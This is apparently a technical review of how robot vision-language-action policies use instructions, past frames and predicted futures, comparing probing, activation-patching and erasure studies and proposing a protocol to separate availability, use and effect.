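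The measure is also fairly coarse. When the researchers shuffled the order of the recorded steps, 87.0% of episodes on the Goal tasks were still classed as following the donor, so a general drift in the donor's direction is often enough to count. A stricter comparison of whole paths still favoured the donor in 90.7% of Goal-task episodes.

The replay shows that activations at the end of the action expert are enough to determine the movement, regardless of the instruction. This would also be true of a policy that followed every instruction perfectly, so a researcher has to intervene earlier to learn whether the words influence the choice of task.

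### Evidence that the words do choose the task

The Goal tasks are the clearest evidence that these policies can use the content of an instruction. From one starting scene, π0.5 performs ten different tasks when instructed and succeeds more than nine times in ten. Without the instruction, its success rate falls below the 10% it would get by always repeating one task. The grocery swaps test the same policy in a setting where training never required it to use the instruction, because each table came with a single task.

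A policy could succeed on the Goal tasks without understanding the instructions, by memorising ten sentences as labels. Hou and Zhao gave π0.5 nine new instructions in Goal scenes, and its success rate fell from 97.0% to 30.0%. The drop is large, but a policy that had only memorised ten labels would probably have done worse.

Grant and colleagues provide the best causal evidence, in an experiment that gets much less attention in their paper than the replay. They replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, then edited the activations in one layer of the vision-language part, mostly at the positions of the instruction's tokens. The edit supplied what the true instruction would have produced there, either by copying the activations or by adding the average difference between the true instruction and the filler. These are the shares of episodes in which the robot completed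 the chosen task:

| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| Filler | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Filler, edited towards the true instruction | 91% | 88% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
| Filler, random edit of the same size | 4% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Filler, edited towards another task | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

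In four of the five policies, the edit restored most or much of the performance, and edits with random or wrong content did not. This comparison is close to the interchange test with a wrong-content donor, and it shows content-specific use more convincingly than any of the swap studies show its absence. The evidence would be stronger if the study had reported whether editing towards another task made the robot do that task. In π0.5, edits at layers 2 and 5 worked after a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed, which fits Wulff and Cangelosi's finding that switched directions had their largest effects in early layers.

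In every test, the edit supplied the only instruction, and the task was one the policy had already learned in that scene. The result therefore doesn't contradict the grocery swaps, where the named task conflicts with the one the policy learned at that table. No one has yet tried the same edit under such a conflict.

Fang and colleagues offer a way to think about the conflict. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid o, \ell) \propto P(a \mid o)\, P(\ell \mid a, o),$$

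where the first factor is how likely an action is given the image alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose the image favours the tomato sauce over the BBQ sauce by 99 to 1, and the instruction favours the BBQ sauce by 10 to 1. The tomato sauce still wins by 9.9 to 1, and the robot fetches the BBQ sauce about 9% of the time. A policy doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the example shows how words can have a substantial influence and still rarely change the outcome.

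If this account is right, removing the usual object should help, and it does. Fang and colleagues removed it from the scenes with former background objects and kept the new instructions. Averaged over three policies, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. Some of the gain may come from there being fewer objects to grab. Running the same scenes without an instruction, or with instructions that name different objects, would separate that effect from the effect of the instruction.

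Their experiment on a physical robot showed both influences. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with a cup, then asked it for a cube, which was not part of this training. It succeeded in five of ten trials, and in four of the five failures it reverted to the trained behaviour.

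## Past frames and predicted futures: decodable but weakly read

Some policies receive an earlier camera frame as well as the current one, and world-action models learn to predict future frames. An earlier frame can hold information that the current one lacks, such as where a bottle stood before the arm moved in front of it. Predicting a frame adds no new information about the scene, because the policy computes the frame from its inputs and random noise, but it can make the information in those inputs easier to use.

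Two studies from 2026 measured availability and use in the same policies, one for the previous frame and one for predicted futures.

### Decoding the previous frame

In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied two sizes of Octo, with 27 and 93 million parameters, and CronusVLA, a policy of about 500 million parameters from another family. They collected 250 pairs of previous and current frames, each with its instruction, from recorded demonstrations.

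Octo has separate tokens for each frame. Liao and Cao pooled the previous frame's tokens into one vector per layer and fitted a linear probe with two different targets:

$$A_1(\ell) = R^2\big(g_\ell(\phi^{(\ell)}),\; s_{t-1}\big), \qquad A_4(\ell) = R^2\big(g_\ell(\phi^{(\ell)}),\; s_{t-1} - \hat{s}_{t-1\mid t}\big).$$

Here $\phi^{(\ell)}$ is the pooled vector at layer $\ell$, $g_\ell$ is the probe, $s_{t-1}$ is a coarse description of the previous frame, and $\hat{s}_{t-1\mid t}$ is the best linear estimate of it from the current frame. $A_1$ measures availability, and $A_4$ measures incremental availability because its target is only the part of $s_{t-1}$ not explained by the current frame.

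In the small Octo, the highest $A_1$ over 81 probe configurations was 0.389 and the highest $A_4$ was 0.019. The corresponding values were 0.362 and 0.015 in the larger Octo, and 0.142 and −0.011 in CronusVLA. Liao and Cao conclude that the stored history is a redundant copy of the present.

That claim is stronger than the probe's results support. The previous frame's tokens begin as an encoding of the previous image, so in the first layer they must hold much of what distinguishes it from the current one. Yet the probe's $R^2$ for the previous frame in that layer was only 0.022. Because the probe missed information that was present there, its low scores in later layers can't show that the information is gone. Pooling 256 tokens into one vector probably loses detail about where things are, and 200 examples are few for a vector with hundreds of entries. The result does show that a simple linear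 readout recovers almost nothing about the previous frame that the current frame doesn't also provide.

### Swapping in another episode's past

To measure use, Liao and Cao replaced the previous frame's activations at one layer with those from a different episode $d$. Octo generates actions from random noise, so even a self-swap moved the average action by about 0.15. They subtracted this floor:

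$$C_\ell = \lVert a(\text{patch}_\ell(x; d)) - a(x) \rVert - \lVert a(\text{patch}_\ell(x; x)) - a(x) \rVert, \qquad \Delta_\ell = C_\ell^{\text{black}} - C_\ell^{\text{clean}}.$$

$C_\ell$ is the contribution of history at layer $\ell$, and $a$ is the action averaged over several samples. The gap $\Delta_\ell$ is how much more history contributes when the current frame is completely black.

In a run with 160 pairs, the gap at layer 4 was 0.043 with a black frame (95% interval 0.016 to 0.069). It was 0.019 with a large part of the frame hidden, 0.015 with a smaller part hidden and −0.010 with the frame blurred, and none of these three differed significantly from zero. Liao and Cao infer that Octo uses history only when it has almost no view of the present.

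The main run, with 200 pairs, gives the contributions behind the gap:

| Layer | Contribution, current frame intact | Contribution, current frame black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 | −0.005 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.008 |

Octo responds to the previous frame in normal operation too, so the word "only" doesn't fit the first column of contributions. At layer 0, swapping the past moved the action by 0.356 with an intact current frame, about three-quarters of the effect with a black one. This is use in the sense of $U_C$, but not necessarily useful memory, since a frame from another episode also conflicts with the current camera image.

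From layer 6 on, the gap is indistinguishable from zero, although the probe still decodes the previous frame with an $R^2$ above 0.30. Liao and Cao checked this with attention knockout, which blocks the tokens that produce the action from attending to the previous frame. The gap under knockout was 0.323 at layer 0, 0.137 at layer 4 and 0.045 at layer 6, and a small but significant gap remained in the later layers. Two different methods therefore indicate that Octo reads the previous frame mostly in its early layers.

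They describe this as the policy severing its dependence on history, which is misleading. The tokens that produce the action may already hold whatever they need from the past by layer 6, as with a late swap of the instruction in π0. Even a policy that relied heavily on memory would show no effect at the last layer. So finding that history is highly decodable but has no effect in late layers is weak evidence that the policy doesn't use it.

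The subtraction also understates small effects. If the noise and the real shift point in unrelated directions, their lengths combine like the two short sides of a right triangle. A real shift of 0.10 with a noise floor of 0.15 would give a measured shift of about 0.18, and subtracting the floor would leave a $C_\ell$ of only 0.03.

### The opposite pattern in CronusVLA

CronusVLA condenses each past frame into a single vector. When the current frame was blacked out, the contribution of history fell from 0.050 to 0.036 in CronusVLA but rose in Octo. Liao and Cao call CronusVLA's pattern "standing use", because the policy uses history all the time and doesn't rely on it more when the current frame is unavailable.

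They also tested whether injecting history from another episode moves the action towards that episode's action. In CronusVLA, it did so by 0.167 more than a random injection (interval 0.106 to 0.227), which is some evidence that the policy uses the specific content of the history. The effect in Octo was significant but smaller, at 0.069 above its own baseline.

Liao and Cao nevertheless call Octo's pathway content-blind, based on three further tests. In one, they injected a pair's own previous frame into a run with a black current frame, and the action did not recover. But the blackout covered only the current frame, so the policy already had the previous frame and the injection could not restore anything.

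All of these experiments were open-loop, so they give evidence of use but not of effect. The models are small by current standards, and "history" means a single preceding frame. With only two policy families, it is also unclear whether the difference between them comes from the architecture, the training data or something else.

### When ignoring the past is reasonable

A policy has no reason to use the past if the present frame already settles what to do. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) writes the value of a past frame $o_k$ for the current action $a_t$ as

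$$I(a_t;\, o_k \mid o_t) \le H(o_k \mid o_t).$$

This bound has the same form as the one on instructions in *LangForce*. The left side is what the past frame adds about the action. The right side is everything in the past frame that the current frame $o_t$ doesn't reveal, and it can be much larger. For example, if someone switched on a lamp between the two frames, the past frame shows that the lamp was off, but this doesn't help the robot pick up a cup.

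The left side is rarely large in ordinary demonstrations. Liao and Cao searched their 250 pairs for cases where something naturally blocked the view, and found three candidates with their loosest criterion and none with stricter ones.

Using history can even make a policy worse. *BPP* (2026) describes the copycat problem, in which a policy infers the demonstrator's recent actions from past frames and learns to continue them instead of responding to the current scene. Continuing the same motion predicts demonstrations well because people move smoothly, but at run time a robot that has paused may stay paused. Octo may work as well as it does partly because it makes little use of the previous frame.

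Testing whether a policy fails to use memory it needs requires a task where identical views call for different actions. In an example from *Divide-and-Remember*, the robot watches a video of a cube being either picked up and moved or pushed with a peg. It then has to move the cube "in the same manner as before", though its current view is the same in both cases.

### Policies that do read their past

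In *SimpleMemVLA*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for tasks of this kind. A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters receives up to about a minute of video from the robot's head camera and writes one sentence about the current subtask. The action head receives the embeddings and activations of that sentence, plus the current joint readings, so its only information about the past comes through the sentence.

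The team then edited the video. Masking one completed pick-and-place lowered the policy's count of completed moves by exactly one. Replacing the decisive part with video from another run made the policy go for the target shown in the replacement. These are clear cases of content-specific use, because the behaviour changed to match the edited history.

On RoboMME, a benchmark of memory tasks, the policy succeeded in 88.3% of attempts. The team rebuilt three other memory designs with the same vision-language model and training setup, and the best of them reached 31.5%. On a physical two-armed robot, the policy succeeded in 58.3% and 70.0% of trials on two tasks where the evidence the robot needs disappears before it acts. Policies can therefore learn to use the past when their tasks require it, although this one is also far larger than Octo and learned from written labels for each subtask.

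A policy can use its memory correctly on average and still go wrong in many individual cases. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) found that the effect of memory conflicted with what the history required in 21.7% of cases for a recurrent policy and 10.0% for one that retrieves past observations, although the average effect was positive for both. In 96 episodes without intervention, the relevant decision was identifiable in 86, of which 52 were correct, 12 violated the history and 22 were ambiguous.

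### Fast-WAM learns to predict but skips prediction at run time

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) joins a 5-billion-parameter video model to a 1-billion-parameter action expert. During training, an attention mask prevents the action tokens from reading the future frames, so at run time the policy can compute actions from the video model's activations for the current frame alone.

Fast-WAM succeeded in 97.6% of attempts on LIBERO, compared with 93.5% for a version that never learned to predict video. On RoboTwin, a two-armed benchmark, the two versions scored 91.8% and 83.8%. A version that generates the future before acting on it scored 98.0% on LIBERO and 91.3% on RoboTwin, so generating the future at run time added little. Yuan and colleagues suggest that prediction helps mainly through what the network learns during training.

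These comparisons are between separately trained policies, so they measure the benefit of learning to predict. They don't show whether the action expert uses the predictive information, because learning to predict video may simply give the network better features for recognising the present scene.

Wang and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with an otherwise identical policy that had learned only from actions. They used a linear probe in each layer to predict $\Delta z$, the change between the compressed versions of the current frame and a future frame. Training on future frames improved the probe's $R^2$ slightly in early layers and increasingly with depth.

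They then found the eight directions at each layer along which small changes would affect the action loss most. In layer 29, the last, a probe restricted to these directions predicted the main component of $\Delta z$ with an $R^2$ of 0.41, compared with 0.71 for random sets of eight directions with matching variance and 0.89 for all directions together. In layer 0, the action-sensitive directions gave 0.64 and the random ones 0.66. In the deep layers, the directions that matter most for action therefore carry relatively little information about the future, though an $R^2$ of 0.41 is still well above zero. Gradients are only a local guide to what the policy uses, so the team next erased the information.

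### Erasing the part of the future that the action doesn't explain

Much of what changes in the next frames is the robot's own arm. A feature that predicts this change also encodes the action, so erasing it would disturb the policy for an uninteresting reason. Wang and colleagues therefore removed whatever the demonstrated action chunk $a$ and the robot's state $s$ could explain:

$$r = \Delta z - W^{*}[a; s],$$

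where $W^{*}$ is the least-squares fit. They used INLP to find between 128 and 192 directions, out of 3,072, that encode the residual $r$, and erased them in four consecutive layers at a time. They changed only the keys and values that the action expert reads, so the video model itself ran normally. As a control, they erased equally many random directions drawn to match the variance of the activations, which avoids the weakness of ordinary random directions in the LEACE comparison.

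The measure of use was the resulting shift in the action, relative to the shift that fresh noise causes:

$$\delta = \frac{\text{median}\; \text{RMS}(\tilde{a} - \hat{a})}{\text{median}\; \text{RMS}(\hat{a}' - \hat{a})}.$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is the action after erasure, $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{a}'$ are normal actions from different noise, and RMS is the root mean square. The team also divided the squared error relative to the demonstrator after erasure by the error before it. These are the results for Fast-WAM on 100 new episodes:

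| Layers | Shift, random erased | Shift, future erased | Error ratio, random erased | Error ratio, future erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| 14–17 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 18–21 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 22–25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 26–29 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 1.28 |

In four of the five groups of layers, erasing information about the future changed the action less than fresh noise did. Wang and colleagues describe the effects as nearly indistinguishable from those of random erasure and conclude that the action pathway barely reads this information.

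"Weakly read" seems right, but "unused" would be too strong. Erasing the future shifted the output more than random erasure did in every row, and 76% more in layers 18–21. Fresh noise can also move the policy from one good movement to another, so a shift less than half as large as the one from fresh noise could still matter if it always pushes the arm the wrong way.

The design of the test also makes a small effect more likely. Each erasure leaves 26 of the 30 layers untouched, and the action expert can read the same information from those, much as the bottle policy could use its second copy of the colour. The least-squares fit also guarantees that the residual has no linear relation to the demonstrated action in the data used for fitting, so using the residual would do little to help a policy reproduce those actions. The erasure may leave intact the predictive information that matters most,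 about changes that accompany the robot's own movement.

More generally, features that are easy to predict may be of little use for acting. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) compared three pretrained image encoders. Future changes were easiest to predict in the features of VGGT, an encoder trained on geometry, with an $R^2$ of 0.404. But a linear probe for the action reached only 0.270 on those features, the lowest of the three. For V-JEPA2, an encoder trained on video prediction, the scores were 0.152 for future changes and 0.432 for the action.

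### RelayWAM adds a pathway

Wang and colleagues responded by building RelayWAM, which gives Fast-WAM a second route from the video model to the action expert. It adds one token for each step of the action chunk. From layer 14 on, these tokens query the current frame's activations, with queries based on the instruction, the robot's state and the current draft of the action. The action expert can attend to these tokens directly. The route adds 35 million parameters to a 6-billion-parameter network, and the policy still generates no future frames at run time.

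The team trained all four combinations to separate the effect of the pathway from the effect of learning to predict. LIBERO-PRO is another set of altered LIBERO tasks.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pathway, no future training | 81.9% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Future training only (Fast-WAM) | 97.6% | 51.5% | 40.7% |
| Pathway only | 96.3% | 56.4% | 39.8% |
| Both (RelayWAM) | 98.2% | 72.0% | 44.7% |

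On LIBERO-Plus, the pathway raised Fast-WAM's success rate from 51.50% to 72.03%. Future-prediction training added 5.2 points without the pathway and 15.6 points with it. Erasing the residual future in layers 12–20 changed RelayWAM's actions markedly but had little effect on Fast-WAM's.

### Was unused information the bottleneck?

The whole improvement on LIBERO-Plus, from 46.3% to 72.0%, has three parts:

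$$\underbrace{25.7}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{5.2}_{\text{future training alone}} + \underbrace{10.1}_{\text{pathway alone}} + \underbrace{10.4}_{\text{only in combination}}.$$

The 10.1-point gain came without any training on future prediction, so the extra structure helped. Part of the gain might still come from predictive information, because the video model had learned to generate video before it was trained on robot tasks.

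The 10.4 points would be expected if Fast-WAM had useful information that its action expert couldn't reach. But the pathway also changed the information itself. It gives the action loss a new route to influence the visual layers, and in a probe at layer 20, future training made the future more decodable with the pathway than without it. RelayWAM may therefore do better partly because it has better information, not only because it uses that information more.

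The combined effect is also much weaker elsewhere. On LIBERO-PRO, future training added 3.7 points without the pathway and 4.9 with it, a difference of only 1.2. On ordinary LIBERO, it added 15.7 points without the pathway and 1.9 with it, although scores near 100% leave little room for a gain. The 15.7-point gain depends on an unusually weak baseline of 81.9%, since Yuan and colleagues got 93.5% from a similar policy without future training.

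The gains on LIBERO-Plus also follow no obvious pattern. With noisy images, RelayWAM succeeded 81.1% of the time, compared with 37.7% for Fast-WAM. With new backgrounds, the rates were 54.7% and 53.7%. Better access to predictions does not obviously explain why the gain was so much larger with noisy images.

So unused information was probably part of the bottleneck, but these results can't show how large a part. A cleaner experiment would freeze a trained Fast-WAM and train only the new pathway and the action expert, so that the available information stays the same. It could then erase information about the future from the pathway's input and measure both task success and the change in the action, to show how much of the gain depends on that information.

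### Access and relevance

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Without Seeing*, separated two changes that RelayWAM makes together. The first gives the action expert access to predictive computation. The video model processes slots for future frames, filled with random noise, in a single pass, and the action expert reads the resulting activations. The second trains extra tokens to encode the kind of movement that connects the current frame to the future one, so that the prediction emphasises the effects of the robot's actions.

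On LIBERO-Plus, their version of Fast-WAM scored 53.6%. Access alone raised the score to 58.5% and the extra training alone raised it to 54.8%, but both together raised it to 76.7%. This supports the idea that access helps little unless the information is relevant to control. As with RelayWAM, though, these policies were trained separately, and the result doesn't show which information the best policy uses.

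Another of their comparisons gives a reason to be cautious about small differences. When they cut the action expert of their Fast-WAM from 30 layers to one, its success rate rose from 53.6% to 57.9%. That 4.3-point gain is almost as large as the gain from access, or the 5.2 points from future training in Wang's study, even though the change added no information about the future.

### Policies that see a generated future

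Whether a policy needs to generate the future at run time seems to depend on how unfamiliar the test is. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) compared Fast-WAM with a policy that first generates a future and then infers the actions that would lead to it. Both used the same video model and action experts of the same size. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, they scored almost the same, at 97.6% and 98.5%.

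The team also trained both policies on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings from 564 scenes, and tested them in new environments. Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of simulated trials, compared with 96.7% for the policy that generates the future. On a physical robot, the rates were 13.3% and 80.0%. In one physical task, Fast-WAM put at least one of three blocks in the bowl in 80% of trials but never all three. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that run-time prediction matters little therefore doesn't extend to these tests.

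Kapoor and colleagues then built iWAM, which gets most of this advantage from a single pass of the video model. A flow-matching video model turns each sample of noise into a particular future, and this process is reversible. In training, they convert the demonstrated future into its matching noise and give the action expert the activations that the video model computes from that noise. At run time, the noise is random. iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of simulated trials, and a variant with a faster action expert succeeded in 85.0% of physical trials.

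The matching step suggests one reason policies may learn to neglect predictions. An action expert trained on futures generated from random noise fitted the demonstrated actions much less well. A generated future might show the gripper closing early around a pair of tongs, while the demonstrator closed it later at the hinge. If predictions often differ from the demonstrated action during training, the action expert can't rely on them. On LIBERO-PRO, however, iWAM did about as well without the matching step.

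### What a policy takes from a predicted future

To test directly whether policies use predicted futures, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, altered the generated futures inside two trained policies whose action tokens can read them. Mixing each of the two future slots with noise, at strengths up to 0.5, changed the actions by less than 1% and hardly affected success rates. Swapping the two slots changed the actions by about 2% on familiar tasks and lowered success rates by 6 to 11 percentage points. On LIBERO-Plus, the same swap changed the actions by 13% to 14% and lowered success rates by 24 to 32 percentage points.

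Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on the temporal order of the future and not on its exact content. But the policies must use some of the content, because swapping the slots only changes which content is in which slot, and that wouldn't affect a policy that ignored content. They probably use something coarse that survives the noise and differs between the nearer and the further future, such as the arm's direction of motion. Inserting a plausible future from a different task, in the right order, would test whether they follow the content.

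The dependence on the predicted future also changes during a task. *Learning to Use Imagination* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 trials on a physical robot in which the near, middle or distant part of the predicted future was disturbed. Disturbing the middle and distant parts did more harm while the robot was searching for or approaching an object, whereas disturbing the near part did more harm during grasping, placing and handing over. An average over whole episodes could therefore make a prediction look unimportant even though one stage depends on it.

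In one case, researchers have located the component that fails to pass the information on. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) studies policies that propose several actions, imagine the result of each and choose the one with the best score. In simulated kitchen tasks, a linear probe's predictions from the imagined future had a correlation of 0.19 with how well the candidate actions turned out. The policy's own scoring component had access to the same imagined future, but its scores had a correlation of 0.01. The imagined frames held information beyond the proposed action, because they still had a correlation of 0.11 after the researchers removed what the action's own activations could explain.

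The likely cause is that training mostly taught the scoring component to tell good situations from bad ones. To choose an action, it must compare options in the same situation, where the differences are much smaller. A correlation of 0.19 is weak, so even a perfect readout of this signal would choose the wrong candidate fairly often.

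## How to design a study that separates availability, use and effect

A full diagnosis requires a probe to test availability, an intervention to test use, and closed-loop runs to test effect. If each test comes out positive or negative, there are eight possible combinations of results. Four are contradictory, and getting one of these suggests that one of the tests is faulty.

| Available | Used | Effect | Meaning | What to check |
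|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The outcome depends on the variable | Whether it changes in the direction the new content calls for |
| Yes | Yes | No | The action changes, but the task absorbs the change | Later corrections, other sensors, success rates at their limit |
| Yes | No | No | The policy does not read the variable at that place | Redundant copies, edits made too late, inputs outside the training range |
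| No | No | No | The information may be missing | Whether the same tests detect a comparable variable |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Contradiction: the probe was too weak, or the edit changed something else | A more flexible decoder, a donor with the wrong content |
| Yes | No | Yes | Contradiction: the intervention missed the route or the moment that matters | Other layers, later stages of the task |
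| No | No | Yes | Contradiction: both internal tests failed, or the runs differed in something else | Starting states, noise, the scene itself |

Use without availability is contradictory because the rest of the network is itself a decoder. Suppose that changing only the encoded colour $C$ in the activations $Z$ changes the action $A$ in a given scene. Someone who sees only the actions can then guess the colour better than chance, and by the data-processing inequality

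$$0 < I(C; A) \le I(C; Z).$$

So the activations must hold the colour in some form, even if a linear probe can't find it.

Effect without use is impossible because two simulated runs with the same starting state and noise stay identical until their actions first differ. The actions may not differ until late in a run. When Suh and colleagues froze the wrist camera, the robots moved almost normally for the first 20 steps, so a test on early frames alone could have missed their dependence on the camera.

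A test that nobody ran, or that was too weak to settle the question, should not count as a "no". *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) describes a review method for social robots that follows one changed fact through the system to the first point where it loses its influence. The reviewer can mark a step as unknown, and infers nothing about later steps from an earlier break. The same approach suits studies of robot policies.

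### The protocol

1. Name the variable and the competing explanation. The variable might be the object that the instruction names, and the competing explanation might be that the robot fetches whatever it usually fetches from that table.
2. Build matched scenes in which the two explanations call for different actions.
3. Check that the test inputs lie within the range of the training data.
4. Fit a probe, with controls, at the place where the intervention will happen.
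5. Intervene there, with the starting noise fixed and with donors that differ from the recipient only in the variable.
6. Confirm the result with a method that has different weaknesses. Liao and Cao, for example, followed interchange with attention knockout.
7. Run closed-loop trials and score each one for the new goal, the old goal or neither. Run the old instruction from the same starting states as a baseline.
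8. Report an interval for every result, and fix the number of trials in advance.

### Scenes that separate the explanations

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses a well-chosen donor to test whether activations inside a VLA policy carry the choice of object or the place to reach for. For example, the recipient scene might have an apple on the left and a banana on the right, with an instruction that names the apple. In the donor scene, the fruits are swapped and the instruction names the banana, so the policy reaches left in both runs.

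The arm should now go right, to the banana, if the copied activations carry the choice of object, and keep going left if they carry a location. A donor that differed only in the name would not separate these possibilities, because the arm would go right in either case. In the three policies tested, activations at the object's name in early and middle layers determined which object the arm went for, while later layers carried the location.

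The study scores each swap with a version of the transfer share $R$ that covers the whole predicted path:

$$E = \frac{d_{\text{swap}} \cdot d_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert d_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}.$$

Here $d_{\text{swap}}$ is the shift from the original path that the swap causes, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the shift from the original path to the reference path, taken when the instruction names the other object in the same scene. This measure excludes sideways disturbances, so it is better evidence of content-specific use than a plain distance.

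However, $E$ can be high even for a policy that barely follows instructions. If naming the other fruit moves the path by only 1 cm, although the fruits are 20 cm apart, a swap that moves it by 0.9 cm in the same direction gives $E = 0.9$. Reporting the shift in centimetres as well would show how small it is.

### Deciding whether an action has changed

Even a harmless rewording changes the action slightly, so a researcher needs a threshold for which changes to count. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) divided each dimension of the action by its usual spread, measured how far paraphrases moved the action, and counted only changes larger than 95% of those the paraphrases caused.

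OpenVLA's first action passed this threshold in 6.8% of 600 trials in which the instruction named a new target. The threshold is set so that about 5% of paraphrases pass, so the action passed only slightly more often for a new target than for a new wording. A small version of Octo passed in 42.7% of trials.

Jin and colleagues also compared the direction of movement with the directions to the correct and wrong objects. When the instruction described the target by its position relative to another object, 54.5% of OpenVLA's actions pointed more clearly towards the correct object. Yet only 7.7% of the actions had changed by more than the threshold, so most of those that pointed towards the correct object would probably have done so under the old instruction too. A direction score therefore needs the score under the old instruction as a baseline.

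### The same variable, checkpoint and situations

The results for availability, use and effect form a diagnosis only if the researcher measures all three under the same conditions. Suppose a policy encodes and uses the target in tidy scenes but does neither in cluttered ones. A researcher who probes the policy in tidy scenes and intervenes in cluttered ones will conclude that the target is available but unused, which is false for both kinds of scene.

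The checkpoint matters because further training can change what information a policy encodes and uses. The main result in *STAGE*, for example, is a gap of 93.2 points between recovering the target (100.0%) and changing the action (6.8%). But the 100.0% comes from Qwen2.5-VL, a separate vision-language model, so it shows only that the target can be worked out from the input. Jin and colleagues therefore also fitted linear probes to OpenVLA's own activations, and these did track the changes of target. Their activation patching had little effect, and they don't claim to have found the internal cause.

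Mismatched variables are easier to overlook. If the probe decodes the object's name but the intervention replaces the whole instruction, the action may change because of the verb.

### Intervals for a small number of runs

Robot trials are few, and success rates are often near 0% or 100%. The usual interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly there. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval instead:

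$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of successes in $n$ runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 25 successes in 25 attempts, as in Sarusi's cup experiment, the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 86.7% to 100%.

The formula assumes independent runs, so ten repeats on each of four tables give less information than one run on each of 40 tables. It also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. For graded scores, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists alternatives such as Hoeffding's inequality.

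*VoLo* (2026) tested each robot system in 42 physical trials and sensibly did not claim a difference between variants whose uncertainty intervals overlapped heavily. However, overlap does not prove that two systems are equal. If both conditions start from the same states, comparing the runs in pairs can detect differences that are not apparent from separate intervals.

### An invented example

The policy and numbers in this example are invented. A robot has learned to fetch either a salt shaker or a pepper shaker. In 40 of the training layouts, both shakers stood on the table, but the instruction always named the salt. To test whether the robot follows the instruction or fetches the salt out of habit in these layouts, the researcher instructs it to fetch the pepper. The policy's activations under this new instruction are no further from the training activations than those from held-out training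 episodes are.

A linear probe on the action tokens in layer 8 identifies the named shaker 98% of the time in layouts it was not trained on. With labels shuffled within each layout, its accuracy is 50%.

The researcher then copies layer 8's action tokens from a run that names the pepper into one that names the salt, with the same images and starting noise. The gripper's planned position at the end of the first chunk moves by 1.2 cm, compared with 0.4 cm from fresh noise alone. The component towards the pepper is 0.8 cm (95% interval 0.5 to 1.1), and the shakers stand 20 cm apart. Copying from a run that names the sugar bowl instead moves the plan only 0.1 cm towards the pepper (−0.2 to 0.4). The researcher also blocks every route from the shaker's name to the action tokens in the pepper run, which moves the plan 0.7 cm back towards the salt.

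Finally, the robot runs once in each layout with each instruction:

| Instruction | Goes for pepper | Goes for salt | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the salt | 0 of 40 (0% to 8.8%) | 39 of 40 (87.1% to 99.6%) | 1 of 40 (0.4% to 12.9%) |
| Fetch the pepper | 5 of 40 (5.5% to 26.1%) | 31 of 40 (62.5% to 87.7%) | 4 of 40 (4.0% to 23.1%) |

In eight layouts the robot went for the salt when the instruction named the salt but not when it named the pepper, and the reverse never happened. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time. For reaching the pepper, the split was five to none, which would occur about 6% of the time under the same assumption.

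| Sentence | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
| "A linear probe can recover the named shaker from the action tokens in layer 8." | Yes, in layouts like these |
| "The planned movement shifts towards the shaker that layer 8 encodes." | Yes, by about 0.8 cm of the 20 cm needed, at the start of a run |
| "Naming the pepper changes what the robot does." | Yes, it goes for the salt less often |
| "With the new instruction, the robot goes for the pepper in 12.5% of runs." | Yes, with the interval 5.5% to 26.1% |
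| "Naming the pepper sends the robot to the pepper more often." | Probably, but five layouts against none is borderline |
| "The policy ignores the instruction." | No, both the plan and the outcome respond to it |
| "The policy follows 12.5% of its instructions." | No, the researcher chose layouts where habit and instruction conflict |
| "Habit overrides the name." | Not yet, because a policy that finds salt shakers easier to grasp would behave the same way |
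| "The weak signal in layer 8 causes the failures." | No, nobody strengthened it in closed loop |

To test the habit explanation, the researcher could name the salt in layouts that training always paired with the pepper. A robot acting from habit would go for the pepper. Testing the claim about layer 8 would require closed-loop runs that apply the internal edit at every step, since the runs above changed the instruction instead.

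### VLA-Trace: from similar activations to behaviour

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5 and OpenVLA in three stages: how training rearranges the activations, which routes the action depends on, and how the robot behaves when images or instructions change.

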